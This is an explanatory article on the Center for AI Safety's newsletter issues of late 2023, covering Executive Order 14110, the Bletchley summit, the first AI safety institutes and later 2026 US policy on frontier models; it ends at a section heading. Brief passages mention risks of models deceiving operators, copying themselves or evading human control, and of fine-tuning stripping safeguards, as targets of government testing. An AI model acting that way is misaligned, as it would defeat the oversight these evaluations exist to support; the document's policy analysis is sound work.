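# The Center for AI Safety's newsletter on November 2023: Executive Order 14110, the Bletchley summit and the OpenAI board crisis

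## The newsletter and its three issues on November 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (AISN) is a free bulletin on artificial intelligence for general readers. Issues #25, #26 and #27, which came out between 31 October and 7 December 2023, covered President Biden's executive order on AI, the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, the first national AI safety institutes, and the dismissal and return of Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

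### Publisher, authors and format

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks. Its review of the year, *AISN #28* (2023), gives its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI" and argues that both research and regulation are needed soon. CAIS wants AI laws, and the newsletter's writers are open about this. Several of their stories report an event and then take a position on it.

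Copies of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) appear on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where the first issue went up on 10 April 2023. CAIS described the newsletter as weekly, and it was for the first four months, but by the autumn issues usually came about two weeks apart. At the end of the year CAIS counted over 7,500 subscribers, including those of a second, technical newsletter. According to the forum bylines, Aidan O'Gara and Hendrycks wrote #25, and Corin Katzke and Allison Huang joined them for #26 and #27.

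An issue takes about seven minutes to read. It opens with a greeting that promises "No technical background required", then explains two or three stories in short paragraphs that start with their main point. One paragraph in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, for instance, begins "Companies must disclose large training runs." Each issue ends with a list of links, mostly one line each: 17 in #25, 19 in #26 and 12 in #27. The list can include important news. In #26, the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reports there that France, Germany and Italy oppose any regulation of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) in the European Union's AI Act, and says that the whole law might be in jeopardy. The same list has a satirical piece about a "Human Safety Summit" that AI systems hold at a server farm outside Las Vegas.

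### Where things stood in October 2023

ChatGPT had been public for eleven months, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. Public discussion of AI as a danger to human survival was newer still, and CAIS had done much to start it. On 30 May it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hendrycks said CAIS released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction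 from AI*.

CAIS later wrote that the statement had moved extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. CAIS was assessing its own work, but some evidence supports the claim. The president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in an annual address, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit.

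O'Gara and Hendrycks noted at the start of #25 that Congress had not voted on any significant AI legislation that year. Instead, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined them on 12 September.

In #25, O'Gara and Hendrycks mistakenly dated the first round of voluntary commitments to June, though nothing else in the issue depends on the month. The text of the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is dated 21 July, and the White House's announcement of the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also places the first in July. The Center for AI Safety's own *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, posted on Tuesday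 25 July, had correctly reported the commitments as news of "Last Friday".

The companies promised to have their systems tested before release, in part by independent experts, and to share what they learned about managing risks. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. Other promises covered outside reports of security flaws, watermarks or similar marks on AI-generated content, and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. The commitments were not binding, but in #16 CAIS welcomed them as a precedent for binding law. It also pointed out a large gap in them, since the companies agreed to look for dangers but not to take any particular action if they found them, even to hold back a model that crossed some "red line".

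The term *frontier AI* recurs in what followed these promises. It means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. The July commitments used it more narrowly, for future models more powerful than any then available. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes this explicit focus on frontier models as a notable feature of the announcement.

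*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. It is a rough guide, since models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. Under the July commitments, this meant searching for ways a model might help someone acquire biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might copy itself. A fixed set of test questions gives a score that others can compare across models. Red-teaming can find problems that nobody thought to put in a test, but its results depend on the attackers' skill and patience, and finding nothing is weak evidence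 of safety.

The third story in #25 is about such testing. The United States, Britain and the G7 group of rich democracies had just backed the idea that companies should evaluate their models for serious risks. O'Gara and Hendrycks approved, but they wanted binding rules that would stop companies from releasing unsafe systems. They also doubted that testing could ever be enough. Even a perfect evaluation of each model would miss two risks they described: armies might build dangerous systems on purpose, and competition could lead companies to automate so much work that wealth and power collect in a few private hands.

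### The three issues and their dates

| Issue | Date | Main stories |
|---|---|---|
| #25 | 31 October 2023 | The executive order on AI; the opening of the UK summit; voluntary evaluations of AI risks |
| #26 | 15 November 2023 | AI safety bodies in the UK, the US and Singapore; results of the summit; new models from xAI, OpenAI and 01.AI |
| #27 | 7 December 2023 | Vitalik Buterin's "defensive accelerationism"; the OpenAI board crisis; the Thune–Klobuchar AI bill |

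The date of #25 is correct, but its story on the summit begins "Today marks the first day", which is a day early. The forum copy went up at 19:24 UTC on 31 October, and the summit opened on 1 November. Wolfe (2023), writing for the magazine *Reason* that morning, had British officials starting their two-day meeting "today". Perhaps the newsletter's sentence was meant for subscribers who would open the email the next morning.

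Issue #26 contains the opposite error. It came out on Wednesday 15 November and described the summit as having "wrapped up on Thursday". The most recent Thursday was the 9th, but the summit had ended on the 2nd, so the passage was probably at least a week old when CAIS sent it out.

The newsletter published no issue in the three weeks between #26 and #27, when the whole OpenAI crisis took place. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, two days after #26, and OpenAI announced the agreement for his return on 21 November. The newsletter first covered the crisis in #27, on 7 December, in a story described as a retrospective. Issue #26 happened to link to a profile of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a member of the board that dismissed Altman.

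### New models, "d/acc" and a Senate bill

About a third of #26 is product news. Elon Musk had launched the AI company xAI in July, and four months later it released its first language model, Grok-1. O'Gara and colleagues reported that Grok-1 beat OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 on several standard tests but fell short of GPT-4 and the best models from Google and Anthropic. xAI had also trained it with much less data and compute than those stronger models used. They concluded from this and from the speed of the work that xAI's bid to become a leading laboratory "might soon be successful". However, they noted that xAI had promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse but had published nothing about the model's hazardous capabilities.

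At its first in-person developer day, OpenAI announced tools for building AI agents, which are systems that take actions towards a goal, and a simpler version called GPTs that lets anyone set up a custom chatbot. It also announced GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and faster than GPT-4 and could take in more text at once. The newsletter raised concerns about OpenAI's decision to let some customers fine-tune GPT-4, or train it further on their own examples. Researchers had already shown that fine-tuning could remove the safety guardrails from GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had not explained how it would prevent this with GPT-4. The newsletter suggested that monitoring might help, because GPT-4 ran only on OpenAI's own service, where the company could watch customer accounts for suspicious behaviour.

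The last model in the issue was Yi-34B, from 01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded seven months earlier by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China. It outscored every other openly released model on a popular set of tests hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. The newsletter warned against taking the scores at face value, because the test questions were public and a developer could have trained the model on the answers. Some people had also found that Yi-34B did less well on other simple tests.

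The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* leads with a summary of an essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain platform Ethereum. Buterin was replying to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He agreed that technology has mostly been good for people, and credited it with longer lives and less poverty, but he made an exception for AI, which he considered a threat to humanity's existence. He also distrusted strict government control as a remedy, because rulers such as Stalin and Mao deliberately caused many of history's worst catastrophes, and AI would make it easier for a brutal state to watch and control its population.

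Buterin proposed speeding up the technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential technological development. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines against pandemics, provably secure software, and food and energy supplies that would survive a nuclear war. He also pointed to prediction markets and Community Notes, the system in which users of X add corrections to posts, as ways to help people find the truth among AI-made persuasion. The newsletter called the essay thoughtful and raised no objections. It did not address whether these defences would arrive in time, which matters a good deal if AI is as dangerous as Buterin believed.

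O'Gara and colleagues were harder on a bill from two senators, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have required companies to assess every two years the risks of AI systems for sensitive fields such as hiring and healthcare, and to self-certify compliance with Commerce Department standards. Online platforms would have had to tell users when content came from an AI. They found the enforcement weak because the Commerce Department would get no extra money for the job and could block a system only if the company had broken the rules on purpose. For accidental breaches, it could impose only a fine.

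Their main objection was that the bill regulated particular uses of AI, so its main provisions would not reach many general-purpose models, including GPT-4. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act had taken the same approach, and the spread of ChatGPT had since forced a debate there about how to handle such models. The objection is fair, but a hiring tool built on GPT-4 would presumably still have counted as a high-risk system, so the bill would have covered some uses of general-purpose models. The real gap was in dangers outside any regulated field, such as someone asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack.

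### Declared interests

Issue #26 includes a one-line note under its story on Grok-1 that Hendrycks "is an advisor to xAI", so readers could consider this when judging the story's hopeful verdict on the company. The other disclosure is in the links of #25, where an item about job openings at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, mentions in brackets that it is one of CAIS's funders. Issue #26 linked to the foundation's new calls for research proposals without repeating this.

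Issue #27 has no such note, although one of its three stories is about a crisis at OpenAI, which #26 had named as a company that xAI might compete with. Regular subscribers had seen the note on Hendrycks three weeks earlier, but anyone who came to #27 first, for the Altman story, could not have learned from it that one of its writers, the director of CAIS, was advising xAI.

CAIS had other ties to the events it covered, which it listed in its 23 December review of the year. Its researchers were helping OpenAI and Meta red-team their models, and it had been one of the main technical advisers to the British government's AI task force on the scientific part of the Bletchley summit. Issue #25 mentioned that Hendrycks would attend the summit, but neither #25 nor #26 mentioned the advisory work.

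The Center for AI Safety still publishes its *AI Safety Newsletter* about every two weeks. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote #86, the issue of 24 November 2026. Like earlier issues, it explains a few stories and includes a list of links. The center says the newsletter now has over 23,000 subscribers.

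## 30 October: Executive Order 14110 and what became of it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the day before newsletter #25 came out. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, and most of it instructs government agencies on subjects from patents to hiring. The newsletter led with Section 4.2, which instead placed duties on private companies.

### What companies had to report

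A president can impose duties on companies by executive order only if a law passed by Congress allows it. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports under the Act.

The duty applied to any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential *dual-use foundation model*. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating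 the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

These companies had to report to the government, on an ongoing basis, their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, along with any measures taken in response. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies were to hand over whatever results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

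Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

In issue #25, the Center for AI Safety wrote that companies "must notify the White House before training begins", which is slightly inaccurate. Companies were to report to the federal government under rules set by the Commerce Secretary, and the order set no notice period before a training run. But the reports had to cover planned training, so a company would normally have disclosed a large run before starting it. The issue later quotes a more accurate summary, which says that companies must "notify the federal government when training the model".

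The newsletter concluded that the order gave the government visibility into AI development but did not oblige companies to adopt "sufficient or effective safety practices". The text supports this, as Section 4.2 sets no passing mark for red-team tests and provides no power to stop the release of a model that does badly. The voluntary commitments of July had the same gap, so the order's main change was to make disclosure compulsory.

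### The thresholds, with a worked example

The order left the Commerce Secretary to define which models and clusters the reporting rules would cover. Until then, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also applied to any cluster of machines in one data centre that were linked at over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

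A cluster exactly at that threshold needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity. Real training runs never reach full capacity, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Built with 2023 hardware, such a cluster would have held roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training. The 29-day run would use about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster would pass it in 42 minutes for about $140,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

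The two main thresholds applied independently. A developer with a cluster half the size could train the same model in twice the time, and would then have had to report the model but not the cluster.

The newsletter described the rule as applying to models that used "significantly more computing power than GPT-4". OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but the research institute Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold of 10^26 is roughly five times that. Epoch's estimates put at least two later models well above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked, and Grok 4, released that July. Others have almost certainly passed it since, but there is no reliable count because the leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. While the order was in force, the general threshold therefore mattered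 mainly for training runs that companies were planning or had under way.

### Cloud customers and synthetic DNA

Because foreign developers can rent American computers instead of buying them, the order required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. US cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The interim test was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the size threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same reports, verify the identity of foreign customers who opened accounts, and keep records of their names, addresses, payments and IP addresses.

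The newsletter oversimplified this by saying that any foreign customer of a US cloud service would need to verify their identity "to the US government". Under the order, resellers would check identities, and the government would learn a customer's identity from the reports on large training runs. The order also only started the rulemaking. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 and had not finalized it when Biden left office.

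The rule on synthetic DNA addressed the risk that someone could buy the DNA of a dangerous pathogen from a commercial supplier. The newsletter explained that some suppliers screened their orders and others did not. The executive order directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, and directed agencies that fund life-sciences research to make the use of compliant suppliers a condition of their grants. The newsletter was about right in saying that federally funded research would have to use suppliers that screen. The rule did not apply to buyers without federal money, who would probably include anyone planning an attack. It could still lead more suppliers to screen, because most want academic customers. The science office published the framework in April 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

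### The case against the order

Training compute is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can gain much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more time to work on each one, which adds nothing to training compute. The order also counted all operations equally, although low-precision ones take much less time and energy.

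Defenders of the threshold replied that it only decided who had to file a report, and that a rough filter is acceptable for that purpose, especially one that a developer can apply before training. The order also allowed the Commerce Secretary to update the numbers regularly. This is a good defence of the reporting threshold in Order 14110, which neither banned models nor cleared them for release on the basis of compute. It would be a poor defence of a rule that did.

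Critics also thought the order stretched the Defense Production Act too far by using it to collect safety test results on commercial chatbots, because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defence. The government answered that the Act explicitly allows it to gather information from industry, which Commerce had done for decades in surveys of defence suppliers. Section 4.2 required only information, which kept it near that precedent, although an open-ended duty to report test results goes beyond an occasional survey. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

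The most politically influential objection was that the order would slow American companies down. Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal what his side called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", a line the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The objection is hard to believe for the general threshold, because a company that can spend well over $100 million on one training run can afford to write a report about it, and the largest developers had already promised the White House that they would do much of the testing. The biological threshold could have been more of a burden, since it could have applied to academic groups with no compliance staff.

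### From implementation to revocation

Agencies moved quickly at first. In January 2024, Commerce began requiring reports from developers, and the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the shared computing resource for academics that #25 had mentioned. In July, NIST published guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and developing it securely, and the new US AI Safety Institute issued draft guidance on misuse. By the order's first anniversary, the White House counted more than a hundred completed actions.

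In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the provisional reporting system permanent, but it never made the rule final. Companies would have reported every quarter on activities under way or planned for the next six months. The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations and raised the networking speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies were then above the thresholds, which is the best available evidence of how many companies would have had to report.

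Issue #27 of the newsletter, in December 2023, linked to Trump's promise to cancel the order if he won back the presidency. He did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever hindered American leadership in AI. The reporting requirement ended after about a year in operation, but the NIST documents remained available to companies that wanted to follow them.

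### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration returned to the subject in 2026 because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In April, the company said it would limit the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington".

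In their client note *New AI Executive Order*, the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report that the White House called off a first signing of the order that followed, when technology executives had already assembled for the ceremony. The original proposal gave the government 90 days to review a model before its release, and the final version cut this to 30, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Trump signed the order on 2 June.

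*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

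| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report to the government, by law | Give access to the model, if they choose |
| Which models | Above a published amount of training compute | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Who sets the threshold | Commerce Secretary | Director of the NSA |
| Main dangers addressed | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
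| Power to block a release | None | None, with an explicit disclaimer of licensing |

The 2026 order addresses the complaint about compute by measuring what a model can do, and it lets officials examine the model instead of relying on a company's account. But a capability test needs a model to test, so it cannot identify a dangerous training run at the planning stage. Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot check whether their models are covered. The definition would also exclude a model that was unusually helpful for making a pathogen but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and points out that major developers could leave gaps in the system by declining to take part.

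The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The public usually gets the model later, so its wait can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick notes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after Trump signed it, the government forced two models off the market by other means.

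Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The department used national security export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

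Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* used press reports to reconstruct how this came about. The Commerce Department had tested Fable before release and had not told Anthropic to hold it back. Shortly after the launch, researchers at Amazon got the model to disclose flaws in software code. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with officials, who were alarmed. The government then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that the findings were minor, and an independent security expert agreed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the controls meant the model could not stay available.

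Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and a week later Transformer still could not say whether the main motive was security or dislike of Anthropic. The administration was already annoyed that the company had widened access to Mythos without telling it. Whatever the motive, the episode shows the weakness of a system without settled rules. The government had tested the model and raised no objection, then reversed itself within days over a finding whose importance was disputed.

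The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted them and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice quoted in Willison, 2026). While the controls were in force, the two sides were negotiating over common standards for judging how serious a *jailbreak* is (a way of getting a model past its safeguards).

OpenAI restricted its next release, GPT-5.6, from the start. On 26 June it introduced the model to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration reportedly approved it.

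### Voluntary review or licensing?

Commentators on both the right and the left have called the result a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the order had really created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress, on the left, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that after the action against Anthropic every developer has to treat a government request as backed by a threat. It also finds the duties in Biden's order small compared with the controls of 2026.

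On the other side, a writer for Just Security made the legal argument that a true permit system would need a statute, that Order 14409 cites none, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run such a system without one. That is probably right about the order, but the action against Anthropic did not depend on it. A company about to launch a product may also prefer a short delay to a long lawsuit, even one it would win. The licensing label fits the events of June well but is harder to apply to the months since, because the public record does not show what happens to a company that refuses.

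The government has added little to that record. Officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, and the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If details of a cyber benchmark would help attackers, that would justify withholding the test questions, but it is a weaker reason to hide what a developer agrees to by taking part. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some basic points that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

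The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued for them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of records that the government had to supply. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a model before its release. Officials were therefore clearing partners at least five weeks before the date on the framework, and continued well after the dispute with Anthropic had ended. The government cited the remaining record,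 a draft executive order from 24 May, as the legal authority for the system.

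## 1–2 November: the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German codes during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, including Vice President Kamala Harris, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and officials from China. The summit produced three agreements, which issue #26 of the newsletter covered in a few short paragraphs.

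| Agreement | Who joined | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | A shared account of the risks and a plan to cooperate |
| "State of the Science" report, 2 November | All the countries represented | A review of the research, led by Yoshua Bengio |
| Safety-testing statement, 2 November | Ten countries, the EU and ten named companies, without China | A plan to collaborate on testing new models |

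### What the governments agreed

The UK government published the full text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories recognised that people might deliberately misuse frontier AI and that developers might fail to keep it under control and in line with human intentions. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed more familiar problems, such as bias and threats to privacy.

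The declaration creates no binding duties. Governments resolved to build a shared body of evidence and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Issue #26 quoted the text accurately and said the declaration set no concrete policy goals. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

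Getting the United States and China to sign the same text on catastrophic risk was still an achievement. But China did not attend the second day, which the British government reserved for countries "with shared values", as Quartz reported. China therefore had no part in the testing statement, which #26 did not mention.

The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) limited the report on the science to summarising existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without making policy recommendations. Bengio and a group of academics would write it, advised by representatives of the participating countries. The newsletter compared this to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), as Sunak had done, but the likeness is loose because governments approve the main summaries of IPCC reports line by line, while Bengio's writers would have the final say over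 their report.

### Did the companies promise early access?

In issue #26, O'Gara and colleagues wrote that "eight leading AI labs agreed to give several governments early access to their models". This was the most important claim in their account of the summit, but the written record only partly supports it.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten companies, or nine if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. The companies and the governments recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release, but no company promised to hand over a model. Many sources at the time, including the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), counted eight companies, probably from a list that left out xAI and counted Google once.

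Other official accounts went further. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and some committed to allowing testing before release. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' decision to deepen Britain's existing access.

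Perrigo (2023), reporting from Bletchley for *Time* in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already agreed in June to give Britain "early or priority access". Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, nor did he say whether governments would receive the models' weights or only be able to send them questions. The type of access greatly affects what a tester can find.

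The best evidence that the summit settled little is the British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In it, the UK government recalled the access pledged to the institute's predecessor in June and said it would "seek" the same access for the institute. It would probably not have written "seek" if eight companies had already made firm promises. The newsletter repeated Sunak's announcement, but made it sound more definite than anything the companies had signed.

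The newsletter also does not mention that participants discussed putting the voluntary commitments on a legal footing, testing models early in training, and requiring developers to prove that some models were safe before deploying them. The chair's summary lists these ideas for future summits, and they come close to the binding rules that O'Gara and Hendrycks had called for in #25.

### Company policies and Sunak's speech

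Issue #25 reported that six leading companies had published their safety policies at Britain's request. That count was probably one short, since the chair's summary lists seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and dates the publication to 27 October, four days before the issue came out. The issue correctly noted that the companies disagreed about open release. Meta argued that releasing models openly makes them safer, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind preferred to keep control of their models to watch for misuse.

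The same story covered the G7's new code of conduct for AI developers. Companies that follow it agree to assess the risks of their systems, invest in security and look for misuse after release. The code is voluntary, as the newsletter said. According to Taylor Wessing, the G7 issued it with eleven broader principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' own reports on how they apply the code.

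Newsletter #25 quoted Sunak's speech of 26 October accurately but selectively. It included his statement that "there is even the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) introduced that risk with the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted the CAIS statement on extinction, which the newsletter placed before the passage on losing control. The newsletter also left out his remark that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk "right now".

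Issue #25 did report Sunak's acknowledgement that some experts think such a disaster will never happen. More seriously, it omitted his policy "not to rush to regulate". Readers of #25 learned that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but only a link in #26 showed that he did not plan to legislate soon.

### The case for testing first

The newsletter justified the new institutes with the *Collingridge dilemma*, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but knows too little about its effects to choose good rules. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and the public depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

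Sunak used the half of this argument that favours waiting when he asked how Britain could write laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The other half of the dilemma favours acting quickly. A public body that tests new models as they appear is a sensible compromise, because it helps a government understand them sooner. But someone must have the power to act on any danger the testers find, and none of the three bodies in #26 did.

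### Britain, the United States and Singapore

Sunak created the British AI Safety Institute by making an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. Its founding paper set out four areas for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model would help someone commit cybercrime, run disinformation campaigns or acquire weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** harms such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy.
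- **Safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards stand up to determined attackers.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to stop it.

#26 correctly reported that the institute was not a regulator. It would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce, and said it would continue the funding at the 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade if the institute still needed it.

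In #25, before these details were public, O'Gara and Hendrycks had suggested that the institute might become a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund and govern together. They imagined countries doing AI research jointly in one place, which would ease the race between them and allow central oversight. The institute instead became part of a British ministry, and it tests models built by private companies. It has worked closely with other governments, but none of them owns a share of it or has given it control over AI development. The newsletter did not return to the idea in #26.

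The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study new risks. Harris announced it in London on the summit's first day, which threatened to upstage her hosts. As #26 pointed out, Congress had given it no money, and NIST had only about 20 people working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, a small fraction of the British budget.

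Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox was a joint project run by a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and a foundation that the agency owns, although the newsletter called it the country's "own body for AI evaluations". Clyde & Co's *Singapore* (2023) counted 16 participants, including model developers such as Google and Microsoft, companies that use the models, such as the bank OCBC, and outside testers such as Deloitte. They would use a common catalogue of tests and look for gaps in it, for example in tests for hiring software or for Singapore's languages and culture.

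On 22 May 2024 the agency designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

### Whose risks, and who was in the room

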